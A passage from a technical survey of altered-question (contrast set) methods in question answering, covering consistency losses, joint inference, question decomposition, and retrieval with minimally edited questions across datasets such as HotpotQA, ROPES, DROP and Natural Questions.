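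If so, subtracting consistency from EM on those questions gives roughly how often a model answered the original correctly and the flip incorrectly. That happened in about 31% of pairs after ordinary training, 8% after plain augmentation, 2% after unlikelihood training and 1% after question-conditional training. The model with ordinary training therefore got at most about 69% of the flips right, compared with 82% of the originals. HGN, by contrast, did no worse on HieraDate's flips than on the dataset's main questions. Dua and colleagues' flips include negated verbs, which may be harder than "born later".

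Most of the increase in consistency, 25.5 of 36.1 points, therefore came from adding the flips as separate examples. Linking the questions mattered more for accuracy on the official set, where it contributed 3.6 of the 6.4 points of F1. Training T5 on comparison questions alone, rather than on all of HotpotQA, raised F1 on those questions even more, by 12.8 points from 65.1.

There is less evidence for choosing one linked loss over another. Dua and colleagues write that all the contrastive losses beat unlikelihood training, but in the published table the two-way loss does slightly worse than unlikelihood on the official set. In the preprint, the full-partition and question-conditional losses tied for the highest F1. The full-partition result depended on how they turned T5's word-by-word probabilities into a score for the whole answer. The preprint's appendix reports 84.7 F1 with one method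 and 81.1 with another.

The NumNet+ experiments also differed in timing. Asai and Hajishirzi, like Dua and colleagues, let their models learn the original questions before introducing any flips. Ho and colleagues trained NumNet+ only on main questions and their flips, with both kinds present from the start, and it failed. It did learn from the main questions alone, so training on those first and adding the flips later would have been an easy remedy to try.

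### ROPES, where the pairs were already there

The HotpotQA results mix two changes, because the models trained with linked questions also saw new questions. ROPES separates the changes better because it already contained many pairs, so Dua and colleagues could change the loss without adding questions. The table shows exact match, except in the pair consistency column.

| Training | Development set | Pair consistency | Official test set | Development set, stricter protocol |
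|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 52.1 | 56.7 | 66.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.3 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 69.0 |
| Answer-conditional | 74.5 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 71.3 |
| Question-conditional | 76.6 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 75.5 |

For the last column, they held back some training questions to choose between versions of the model, and used the development set only for the final test. The question-conditional loss still added 9.4 points. This gain is the best evidence that training on two questions together can teach a model something that training on them separately does not.

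The gain on the official test set was only 3.8 points. Dua and colleagues point to earlier work that found the same pattern and attributed it to differences between ROPES's training and test questions. If so, linking helped mainly on questions like those the model had trained on.

The higher consistency also has to be judged against accuracy, since a more accurate model will get more pairs right even if it is no better at telling the two questions apart. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how much consistency to expect at each level of accuracy. If a model answers a share *α* of the questions correctly, its pair consistency can't exceed *α* or fall below 2*α* − 1. If its correct answers fall at random among the pairs, consistency will be close to *α*².

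For ordinary training on ROPES, *α* is 0.657, so random placement would give a consistency of about 43%, but the actual figure is 52.1%. For the question-conditional loss, random placement would give about 59%, and the actual figure is 64.7%. Both models are more consistent than chance, but the one trained with the question-conditional loss is slightly closer to it. Johnson and Marasović calculate the probability that an equally accurate model with randomly placed answers would be no more consistent, and get 100% for ordinary training, unlikelihood and contrastive estimation. They count this in favor of the new losses, which raised accuracy and consistency without lowering that probability. It also means that consistency on ROPES rose no more than expected from the rise in accuracy.

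They then tried contrastive estimation themselves on CondaQA, a dataset about negation in which people edited the passages. They used two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a model already trained on many question-answering datasets. With the larger size, the best combination of losses raised consistency from 60.7% to 63.8% when the edit removed a negation, and from 56.1% to 58.7% when it changed what the negation applied to. Judging by the percentages, there were 196 pairs of each kind, so the gains amount to six and five pairs. Several other settings matched ordinary training or did slightly worse.

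### The wrong answer has to be plausible

When a dataset has no pairs, contrastive estimation can compare the correct answer with wrong answers that the model generates. Dua and colleagues tried this on all of HotpotQA, using the baseline model's most probable alternatives. F1 rose from 81.1 to 83.3 with two alternatives, but only to 81.8 with four. They usually found only two distinct answers among the generated answers, and the rest were ungrammatical variations.

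Contrastive estimation barely helped on Quoref, whose questions require a reader to keep track of who is who. It scored 85.0 F1, compared with 84.8 for ordinary training and 83.9 for unlikelihood. The baseline model was already very confident, typically giving its first choice about 22 times the probability of its second, compared with 1.6 times on HotpotQA's comparison questions. The second choice was often a garbled version of the first, and a model learns very little from being trained to prefer the correct answer to a garbled copy of it. A flip avoids this problem by supplying an alternative that is a sensible answer to a nearly identical question.

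### Linking the steps instead of the answers

A linked loss doesn't have to compare answers. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural module network, which turns a question into a short program and runs it on the passage. For "Who kicked the longest field goal?", the program should find all the field goals, pick the longest, and find the kicker, but the first step often found only the longest one. The final answer was still correct, but the same step failed on "How many field goals were scored?"

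Gupta and colleagues paired questions that share a step and penalized the model if the step gave different results. Some of their pairs were flips, in which they replaced a word such as "largest" with "smallest" and switched the corresponding step of the program. Others added a simple question such as "What were the field goals?" If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the shared step gives to each word of the passage in the two questions, the penalty is

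KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), where KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P* / *Q*)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The method needs no answer to the added question, so it avoids the labelling errors that can arise when a program switches one name for another. On a part of DROP, F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5 when all the kinds of pair were combined. The steps also became much more accurate, as an error measure that compares their output with human annotations fell from 46.3 to 13.0.

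Like Asai and Hajishirzi's penalty, this one can be satisfied by two results that are equal but wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained on a smaller set of questions that asked for the longest, the shortest or the number of things, and varied which of these types had pairs. With pairs only for "longest" and counting questions, F1 on counting rose from 36.2 to 43.0, but the error measure fell only from 110.4 to 99.2. The model could satisfy the penalty by finding only the longest field goal for both the original question and the added one. This shortcut no longer worked when questions about the shortest field goal also had pairs, and F1 on counting reached 58.8 while the error measure fell to 25.9.

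### Linking the questions only at test time

Dua and colleagues also found a way to use pairs without any new training. Given a comparison question, a program writes its flip and identifies the two candidates. The model scores both candidates for both questions, and the program then chooses the better of the two consistent assignments. It answers A to *q*₁ and B to *q*₂ if

*p*(A | *q*₁) + *p*(B | *q*₂) > *p*(B | *q*₁) + *p*(A | *q*₂)

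They call this joint inference. In the worked example the sums are 1.1 and 0.9, so it gives the correct answer to both questions, although the model was undecided on one of them. It can also correct a model that answers A to both. If A has a probability of 0.9 for *q*₁ and 0.8 for *q*₂, the sums are again 1.1 and 0.9. Joint inference works here because the changed word lowers the probability of A, though not enough to change the model's answer when each question is taken separately.

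| Training | F1, each question alone | F1, joint inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Plain augmentation | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| Unlikelihood | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Contrastive estimation | 85.8 | 90.1 |

These scores are for the 93% of official comparison questions that the program could flip. Joint inference raised the baseline's score by 6.5 points, almost as much as contrastive estimation did, and added a further 4.3 points to the model trained with contrastive estimation.

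Part of the gain from joint inference may come from restricting the model to two candidate answers rather than from considering the questions together. The restriction rules out incomplete names and anything else the model might have written. Letting the model choose between the two candidates for each question separately would show how much this restriction contributes, but Dua and colleagues do not report that comparison.

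Joint inference can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the correct answers are A for *q*₁ and B for *q*₂, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 for *q*₁ and 0.75 for *q*₂. The model alone gets *q*₁ right. But the correct pair of answers sums to 0.85 and the reversed pair to 1.15, so joint inference gets both questions wrong. And because joint inference always gives opposite answers, its violation rate is zero whether or not the model understood the question.

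### Linked training in large language models

Developers still mostly train language models on one input at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is behind several persistent failures, including contradictory answers and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They propose adding a function that scores a model's outputs on related inputs together. A flip fits their scheme as a case of equivariance:

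*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *g* changes "first" to "later" in the question, and *g*′ switches the answer to the other name. Pres and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary loss alongside the new function "to prevent trivial solutions", such as a model giving both correct answers the same low probability. They also cite experiments in which training for consistency made a model more sycophantic.

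*IOPO* (2024), a method for teaching models to follow complicated instructions, is similar to Dua and colleagues' joint loss. It takes two instructions and a response to each, and trains the model to prefer the two matched instruction-response combinations to the two mismatched ones. This requires knowing which response belongs to which instruction, just as contrastive estimation requires the correct answer to each question. Methods that aim only for consistency don't have correct answers to guide them. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents ways to repair contradictions in models' answers about order and position, but reports finding no effective way to make the answers both consistent and true.

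## Can the reasoning behind a question be altered, and not only one word?

Most of the altered questions described so far differ from their originals by an opposite, a "not" or two swapped names. A program can also change the reasoning a question requires, for example by asking the model to subtract two dates instead of comparing them. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) do this by changing a list of the reasoning steps behind a question and then writing a new question to match.

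### Writing a question as steps

The list follows a format from *BREAK It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020). Each step is a short instruction in ordinary English, and it can refer to the result of an earlier step by number. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes three steps: "return Colorado", "return the border states of #1", and "return the number of #2". There are 13 types of step, including selecting, filtering, counting, comparing and subtracting.

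Crowd workers wrote these steps for 83,978 questions from ten datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, and in a check, 97.4% of them were correct. The model that Wolfson and colleagues trained to produce the steps got only 54% right in a manual check. A new question built on faulty steps may be faulty too.

### From "founded first" to "how many years after"

Suppose a question asks "Which gallery was founded first, A or B?" The passages say that A opened in 2004 and B in 1998, so the answer is B. The program first breaks the question into steps:

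1. Return when gallery A was founded.
2. Return when gallery B was founded.
3. Return which is the lowest of #1 and #2.

The program then changes a step by rule, for example by replacing the last step with "return the difference of #1 and #2". A language model trained to turn steps into questions then writes "How many years after gallery B was gallery A founded?" Finally, the program has to find the new answer, which is 6.

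This last stage is the hardest because the original answer, "B", doesn't contain either date. If the program had changed "lowest" to "highest", it could have switched the answer to the other gallery, as the flipping programs do. Instead, it has a reading model answer the first two steps from the passages, then does the subtraction itself. If the reading model gets either date wrong, the new answer will normally be wrong too.

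When the program can't work out an answer, it can still record a constraint that the answer must satisfy. The answer to "how many years" must be a number, so a model that replies "gallery B" is wrong, even if the correct number is unknown. If "how many more people than households" is changed to "how many people and households in total", the new answer can't be smaller than the old one, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never less than their difference. These constraints can catch wrong answers, but an answer that satisfies them may still be wrong, so they are more useful for testing than for training.

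### Six kinds of change

Geva and colleagues use six rules. The table gives a simple illustration of each.

| Change | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the comparison | Which gallery was founded first? | Which gallery was founded last? |
| Change the last step | Which gallery was founded first? | How many years after B was A founded? |
| Replace the arithmetic | How many more adults than children are there? | How many adults and children are there? |
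| Replace the true-or-false condition | Are both plants trees? | Is neither plant a tree? |
| Add a true-or-false step | How many teams did the league start with? | Did the league start with 13 teams? |
| Remove a step | How many adults, excluding seniors, live there? | How many adults live there? |

Flips are in the first row. They leave the steps that find the facts alone and reverse only the step that chooses between them.

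The other changes can expose shortcuts that flips miss. For example, a model can answer both versions of a flipped question from the order of the names alone, but it needs both dates to answer "how many years after". Removing a step exposes a different shortcut, in which a model has learned to jump to the end of a familiar chain of facts whatever the question asks.

These changes are harder to interpret than flips, though. "Founded first" and "founded last" require the same work, so a model that reads properly should do about equally well on both. Subtracting two dates may be harder than comparing them, so a lower score on the subtraction question doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut on the original. A failure after removing a step is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the new question should be easier.

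The answers can also be harder to determine. If both plants are trees, the answer to "Is neither plant a tree?" is no. If they are not both trees, the answer depends on whether either of them is, which we can't determine from the original "no".

### How many questions, and how good?

Geva and colleagues applied the rules to the development sets of DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC, a dataset whose passages give only part of the information needed.

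| Dataset | Original questions altered | Share of development set | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 6,053 | 63.5% | 61,231 |
| HotpotQA | 5,199 | 70.2% | 8,488 |
| IIRC | 587 | 45.1% | 2,450 |

The coverage is the main advantage over flipping, which leaves most of HotpotQA untouched.

Crowd workers checked samples of the new questions and found at least 85% valid on each dataset. That is a good rate for a process that can go wrong in so many places, but up to about one question in seven could still be faulty.

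Models did much worse on the new questions, with F1 falling by 13 to 36 points. Faulty questions could account for a good part of the smaller falls, but not all of the difference, because models also score lower on the questions that people have approved. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts*, tested a version of T5 with three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With yes/no questions removed, it scored 82.0 F1 on DROP's development set and 63.6 on the approved questions made from it.

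Consistency over each group of questions was below 40%. This is less worrying for DROP, where each altered original has about ten new versions, than for HotpotQA, where groups average fewer than three questions. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get a whole group of 11 right only 31% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

### Training on the altered questions

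Geva and colleagues also added generated questions to the training data. This helped close the gap between scores on original and altered questions without lowering scores on the original ones. The result resembles those for flips, and it shows that models can also learn from a much wider range of changes.

The gain barely carried over to altered questions written by people. On the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues made for DROP, F1 rose only from 60.4 to 61.1, which Geva and colleagues do not count as significant. The set has 947 examples, so the increase is equivalent to about seven more correct answers.

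One explanation is that the training questions and the generated test questions come from the same six rules and the same question-writing model. Training may have taught the models to handle those rules, or the slightly unnatural wording of the questions, more than it taught them to reason. Gardner and colleagues had kept contrast sets out of training because they feared this kind of result. The human edits also include changes that none of the six rules produces, such as altering the dates in a passage.

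The results after training are not broken down by kind of change, so it is unclear which kinds improved. The rise could have come mostly from flips, which need only one reversed choice, or from changes that introduce a new type of answer. The distinction matters because flips are far easier to make and label.

### Changing the passage to fit the steps

Trivedi and colleagues use the same kind of steps for the opposite purpose. They mostly keep the question and write a new passage in which skipping a step gives the wrong answer.

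Suppose the question is "How many touchdowns did Edward throw in the 1st quarter?" If the passage mentions only Edward's touchdowns, a model can ignore his name and still answer correctly. Their program generates a passage in which Edward threw touchdowns ABC, DXE, FGH and PQR, and the first-quarter touchdowns were ABC, DXE, MNF and IOU. The answer is 2, but a model that ignores either Edward or the quarter will count 4. The passage also includes facts about Tom's touchdowns in the second quarter, which would give a different answer to a slightly different question. Without these facts, the passage would contain only one complete chain of facts, and a model could follow it while ignoring the question.

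The resulting dataset, TeaBReaC, has 525,000 training questions covering about 900 sequences of steps. Trivedi and colleagues trained models on it before training them on DROP. The table compares the F1 scores of these models with those of models trained only on DROP.

| Model | DROP development set | Contrast set written by people | Approved questions from Geva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
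| BART-large | 72.3 → 81.3 | 53.7 → 61.8 | 51.5 → 59.3 |
| T5-large | 76.1 → 81.4 | 53.4 → 60.1 | 56.4 → 63.2 |
| T5, three billion parameters | 82.0 → 86.7 | 61.8 → 66.8 | 63.6 → 69.7 |

The gains on the human-written contrast set are much larger than the 0.7 points from adding altered questions. The models improved by similar amounts on ordinary DROP questions, although Trivedi and colleagues describe the gains as greater robustness. Altered questions therefore remained about as much harder than ordinary ones as before. BART-large scored 18.6 points lower on the contrast set than on the development set before the extra training, and 19.5 points lower after it. For the largest T5 model, the gap went from 20.2 points to 19.9.

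More varied training questions improved the results. In tests with T5-large, training on single steps alone added 0.5 to 2.3 points on the two altered sets, and questions with several steps added another 2.7 to 3.5. Reducing the share of the most common sequences of steps added 1.7 to 2.8 more. This adjustment cut the ten most common sequences from 70% of the examples to 4%.

Trivedi and colleagues don't expect such large gains on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts in simpler ways.

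*CRiT-QA* (2026) also changes the facts, but for testing. It starts from MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies the steps for each multi-hop question, and replaces the facts in those steps with invented ones. If one step's answer is the subject of the next, the invented answer is used there too. A language model then writes passages that fit the new facts. A model that relies on remembered facts will give the old answer, which is no longer correct.

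### Can a model learn the steps instead?

Training a model on the reasoning itself might seem a more direct way to make it reason properly. In a 2023 experiment with BigBird, Ho and colleagues trained some versions of the model to answer the question and also to identify the sentences that supported the answer, list the facts linking the question to the answer, or do both. None of the versions trained on altered questions, so the experiment tests whether supervising the reasoning can replace training on such questions.

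For 2WikiMultiHopQA, they made one altered question from each of the 12,576 development questions. They inverted the comparison questions and replaced each of the others with one of the steps needed to answer it. If the original asked about the father of a film's director, the new question might ask only who directed the film. For HotpotQA, they used 659 questions generated by Geva and colleagues' program, and a second set of 134 that crowd workers had approved. The HotpotQA models had only 3,671 training questions, because few questions in that dataset have annotated facts.

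The table shows F1.

| Trained to give | 2Wiki, original | 2Wiki, altered | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, altered | HotpotQA, altered and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.9 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 51.2 | 46.7 |
| Answers and supporting sentences | 78.7 | 43.6 | 69.0 | 52.5 | 43.9 |
| Answers and facts | 78.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 | 52.2 | 36.9 |
| All three | 79.4 | 42.7 | 69.4 | 51.1 | 38.2 |

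Reasoning supervision helped a little on the original questions but did not help on the altered ones from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model trained only on answers did best. The approved HotpotQA set shows the same pattern but is very small. The difference in exact match between the first and last rows is eight questions.

The supervision did weaken another shortcut, which was relying on the position of the evidence. When Ho and colleagues moved the relevant facts away from the start of each passage, the model trained on all three tasks lost 21 points of F1 on comparison questions in one run, while the answers-only model lost 28. The smaller loss is probably because the model had learned to point to the evidence.

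This would not help with flips, because "Who was born first?" and "Who was born later?" have the same supporting sentences and the same two birth dates. A model can learn to find both dates without learning which one the question requires. Ho and colleagues similarly note that the annotated facts leave out the comparison itself.

They suggest two other reasons. First, the model learned facts by labelling the relation between two names, which is a different task from answering a question, and it ignored the order of the facts in the chain. Second, the part of the model that chose the answer didn't receive the list of facts as input, so the answer didn't have to agree with the facts. In one example, the model correctly placed one airport in Canada and another in the United States, then answered "no" when asked if they were in different countries.

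Across the whole altered set, correct facts were only weakly linked to correct answers. The version trained on answers and facts answered 32.8% of questions correctly when its facts were right and 32.5% when they were wrong. For the version trained on all three tasks, the figures were 37.5% and 30.7%. These comparisons mix easy and hard questions, but they give little sign that the models used the facts they had listed.

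Teaching the steps did help NumNet+ with flips when the steps took the form of questions, as in HieraDate. Ho and colleagues recommend trying that form more widely.

### Why the fall to 46.1 can't be blamed on inversion

About 46% of the altered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions are inverted comparisons, and the rest ask for a single step. There are no separate scores for the two types. On the original questions, the answers-only model scored 83.7 on comparisons and 72.9 on the others.

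Suppose inversion did no harm, and the model still scored 83.7 on the comparisons. It would then need to have scored about 14 on the single-step questions to average 46.1:

0.46 × 83.7 + 0.54 × 14 ≈ 46.1

Now suppose the single-step questions did no harm, and the model scored 72.9 on them. Its score on the inverted comparisons would have been about 15:

0.46 × 14.6 + 0.54 × 72.9 ≈ 46.1

The model would have no trouble with the deciding word in the first case, but would almost always ignore it in the second. A model that always repeated its original answer would score roughly 16 on the inversions, because it would be right mainly where it had got the original question wrong. The overall score is compatible with both cases and with anything in between.

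Single-step questions caused some of the errors. When asked who directed the film *Polish-Russian War*, the model correctly listed Xawery Żuławski as the director but answered with the name of his father, Andrzej. It seems to have continued through its usual chain of reasoning and answered a longer question than the one it was given. Training on "born first" and "born later" questions would not remove this shortcut.

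### Altered questions about pictures

Finding the new answer is easier when a dataset includes a record of the facts. GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, has a scene graph for each picture that lists the objects, their colors and other attributes, and their relative positions. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, used these graphs to alter questions that fit one of six patterns.

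If a picture shows a fence near a puddle, the answer to "Is there a fence near the puddle?" is yes. A program can replace "fence" with "wall", check that the scene graph contains no wall, and change the answer to no. It can also flip a relation, changing "to the left of" to "to the right of".

People answered 72.3% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 76.6% of the originals, and mistakes in the scene graphs explained most of this difference. Accuracy fell much more for MAC and LXMERT, two models designed for such questions. On the left/right flips, it fell from 71% to 38% for MAC and from 93% to 55% for LXMERT. Guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time, so MAC must often have repeated its original answer.

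Bitton and colleagues then added about 80,000 altered questions to the 943,000 in GQA's training set.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 64.9% → 64.4% | 51.5% → 68.4% |
| LXMERT | 83.9% → 82.6% | 67.2% → 77.2% |

Both models improved substantially on altered questions and did slightly worse on the originals. The results were very similar when Bitton and colleagues removed enough original questions to keep the training set the same size, so the extra data did not cause the improvement. This control makes the experiment more convincing than the one with HieraDate. But the test questions follow the same six patterns as the training questions, so the models may have learned those patterns.

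Consistency in the experiment also depended on the size of the group. Before the extra training, LXMERT answered every question in a group correctly 63.4% of the time when each original question had one altered version. The figure fell to 46.1% when there were up to five altered versions, although the model's accuracy on individual altered questions hardly changed.

### Running the steps as code

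For arithmetic problems, a program can calculate the new answer directly. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) start with problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and solutions written as short Python programs. They change the code, have a language model write the change into the question where necessary, and run the code to get the answer. As a check, the language model translates the new question back into code, which must give the same result. In a manual review of five kinds of change, between 0% and 6.7% of the new problems were faulty.

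Nearly all the language models tested, which came from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, lost around 10% in accuracy when only the numbers changed. They lost more when an added statement changed the logic, for example by making one quantity depend on another.

Xu and colleagues also addressed the objection that altered questions are simply harder. When they compared problems with the same number of calculations, models still scored lower on the altered ones. Models also scored lower on problems with altered logic that took three calculations than on original problems that took seven.

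Without retraining, most models did significantly better on the altered problems when the eight worked examples in each prompt included both original problems and their altered versions. Examples of only one kind worked less well, so the benefit seems to have come from combining the two.

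## What if the altered question needs another passage or has no answer?

A flipped comparison is the easiest altered question to work with because the same passages answer both versions and the new answer already appears in the question.

After most small changes to a question, the original passage may not contain the new answer. For example, changing "stop" to "start" in "When did Australia stop using one cent coins?" changes the answer from 1992 to 1966, and the passage that gives the first date may not mention the second. A system that searches for its own passages may then have to find a different one, while a system that has only the first passage has to recognize that the answer isn't there.

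### Finding a different passage

In open-domain question answering, the system receives a question without a passage. A retriever searches a large collection, usually Wikipedia, and a second model, called the reader, answers from the passages the retriever finds.

The dense passage retriever (DPR) is a widely used example. It contains two BERT models, one of which turns a question into a vector and the other a passage. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors:

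*s*(*q*, *p*) = *E*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*q*) · *E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*p*)

The passage vectors don't depend on the question, so a system can compute them in advance and search millions of passages quickly. But DPR also reduces the question to a vector before comparing it with any passage, so if two questions differ by one word and get nearly the same vector, it returns nearly the same passages for both.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, measured how often this happens. They took questions from the training set of Natural Questions, which contains real questions from Google users, and gathered altered versions from two sources. One was AmbigQA, in which people had rewritten ambiguous questions from Natural Questions as several more specific ones. The other was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language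 model. For each original question, they showed it some examples and had it write ten similar questions with different answers.

They kept an altered question only if it differed from the original by at most three words and another retriever, Contriever, gave the two questions very similar vectors. They also removed paraphrases and any question whose only new word was "first", "last", "new", "next", "original" or "not", because InstructGPT often made questions unanswerable by adding these words. This rule probably also removed some questions that swapped "first" and "last".

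For the InstructGPT questions, Zhang and colleagues accepted the model's answer if it matched the highlighted answer in a Google search. Otherwise, annotators looked up the answer, and the team dropped the question if two annotators disagreed or either considered it unanswerable. This left 2,293 questions from InstructGPT and 1,050 from AmbigQA. In the InstructGPT set, 22.5% of the edits replaced a word with its opposite. Many others changed a noun, number or date, such as the season of a television series.

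With five passages from DPR, the reader answered 43.2% of ordinary Natural Questions test questions correctly, but only 25.8% of the InstructGPT set and 19.7% of the AmbigQA set. About 70% of the passages DPR retrieved for an altered question were ones it also retrieved for the original.

The altered questions may be harder for other reasons. For example, they have fewer accepted answers, averaging 1.18 in the InstructGPT set and 1.79 in the ordinary test set. But BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, did almost as well on the InstructGPT set as on the ordinary one. Its top passage contained an answer for 23.2% of ordinary questions and 21.1% of altered ones. DPR did better than BM25 on both sets, but its figure fell much further, from 46.6% to 31.5%. The filter probably exaggerates the difference between these drops, since it kept only questions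 that a similar retriever had trouble telling apart.

### Pulling paraphrases together and pushing altered questions apart

DPR's ordinary training compares one question with several passages. If *p*⁺ is a passage that answers the question and each *p*⁻ is one that doesn't, the loss is

*L*<sub>passage</sub> = −ln [exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) / (exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) + Σ exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁻))]

This loss never compares two questions directly. Zhang and colleagues added one that does, using a paraphrase *q*⁺ and altered questions *q*⁻:

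*L*<sub>question</sub> = −ln [exp *s*(*q*, *q*⁺) / (exp *s*(*q*, *q*⁺) + Σ exp *s*(*q*, *q*⁻))]

Here *s* is the dot product of two question vectors. The loss falls when the original question becomes more similar to its paraphrase or less similar to the altered question. Other questions in the same batch also serve as negatives. The full loss is *L*<sub>passage</sub> + λ*L*<sub>question</sub>, where λ is again a weight.

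They made the paraphrases by translating questions into one of six languages and back. The altered questions came from PAQ, a bank of questions that a program had generated from Wikipedia passages. They searched PAQ for questions similar to each training question and applied the same filters as for the test sets, which left about 33,000 altered questions. Each PAQ question comes with the passage that produced it, so DPR could also learn which passage to find for the altered question.

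They also tested two simpler losses. One penalizes only the similarity to the altered question, *s*(*q*, *q*⁻), without using the paraphrase. The other requires the paraphrase to score higher than the altered question by a fixed margin.

In one test, DPR ranked 50 passages, only one of which was correct. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct passage's position. A score of 1 means the correct passage always came first.

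| Training for the smaller DPR | Natural Questions | AmbigQA set | InstructGPT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.784 | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| With random PAQ questions | 0.781 | 0.557 | 0.524 |
| With altered PAQ questions | 0.783 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| With altered questions and question loss | 0.791 | 0.569 | 0.547 |

The question loss improved all three scores. Adding the altered questions without this loss raised the score on one altered set and lowered it on the other, so linking the questions mattered more here than in Asai and Hajishirzi's experiment on HotpotQA.

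The gains were smaller when DPR had to search all 21 million passages and the reader had to answer. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues used the loss without the paraphrase because it worked best. The table shows exact-match scores with five passages.

| Training for the smaller DPR | Natural Questions | AmbigQA set | InstructGPT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2 | 19.7 | 25.8 |
| With random PAQ questions | 44.8 | 19.1 | 25.4 |
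| With altered PAQ questions | 43.4 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| With altered questions and question loss | 44.7 | 21.8 | 26.7 |

The new training didn't lower scores on the ordinary test, but random extra questions helped just as much there. The new training produced a little over 20 more correct answers than ordinary training on each altered set. The larger version of DPR gained about 3 points on each set.

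Even these modest gains may be overstated. Zhang and colleagues had no separate development set of altered questions, so they used the two test sets to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. They also picked the best form of the new loss and its weight, which gave their method more chances to score well by luck.

A short calculation helps explain why pushing the questions apart isn't enough. Let *u* and *v* be the vectors of the original and altered questions, and *a* and *b* the vectors of their correct passages. To rank each question's own passage above the other, DPR needs

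*u* · (*a* − *b*) > 0 and *v* · (*a* − *b*) < 0

DPR can't satisfy both conditions if *u* and *v* are equal. The question loss makes them different, but it contains neither *a* nor *b*, so it doesn't specifically separate them along the direction that distinguishes the two passages. DPR has to learn that direction from the passage loss. This fits the study's finding that less overlap between the two sets of retrieved passages did not always mean better retrieval.

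The reader also seems to do worse on altered questions. When the ordinary DPR retrieved 20 passages per question, at least one contained an answer for 81.2% of ordinary questions and 73.2% of the InstructGPT set. The reader answered 49.1% and 29.3% of all questions correctly, or roughly 60% and 40% of those with a passage containing an answer. Some of those passages probably contain the right words by accident, but better retrieval alone is unlikely to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues did not train the reader on altered questions or report how often the system answered both an original question and its altered version correctly.

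### The cost to ordinary searches

Similar training has done more damage to other retrievers. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each document has its own query, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. DPR succeeded on 6.5% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from random ranking.

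Training on such pairs raised one DPR-like retriever's score on them from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a general search benchmark, was only 0.06. The version that van den Elsen and colleagues chose by average score on both tests reached 48.9% on the pairs and 0.20 on MS MARCO. When training a retriever this way, it is therefore worth monitoring its performance on ordinary searches throughout.

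*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off. The team had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained a text encoder to place "I will go to school" closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". The encoder's score on the negation pairs rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, but its average on general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

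One way to limit the damage is to leave the retriever unchanged. *NSFL* (2026) does this for negated queries by comparing the scores a document gets for the two queries in a pair:

new score = 2*S*(*q*₂, *d*) − *S*(*q*₁, *d*)

Here *q*₂ is the negated query and *q*₁ the positive one. If the negation lowers a document's score, the formula doubles the drop. Doubling the drop raised accuracy on single queries by 7 to 10.5 percentage points. Like Dua and colleagues' joint inference, the formula requires both versions of the question at test time.

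Another approach adds a separate component for dates. In *TEMPS*, Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether two texts refer to compatible times, and combined its score with an existing retriever's. On TimeQA, where changing a year can change the answer, the combined score raised the share of correct answers from 29.2% to 38.5% with the E5 retriever. On TempReason, another dataset of questions about time, it put the correct passages in the top five less often with all four retrievers tested.

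Hassani and colleagues also report beating TSContriever, a retriever trained on questions with altered dates. Most of that advantage seems to come from E5. On the benchmark they used, E5 alone found 61.2% of the relevant passages in its top five results, compared with 52.7% for TSContriever. Adding the new component to E5 raised its figure to about 64%. So the result doesn't show that training on altered questions is the weaker method.

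### When the passage contains no answer

In the other hard case, the passage stays the same but doesn't answer the altered question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced the main benchmark for this, SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. Crowd workers wrote them to resemble answerable questions and made sure each passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

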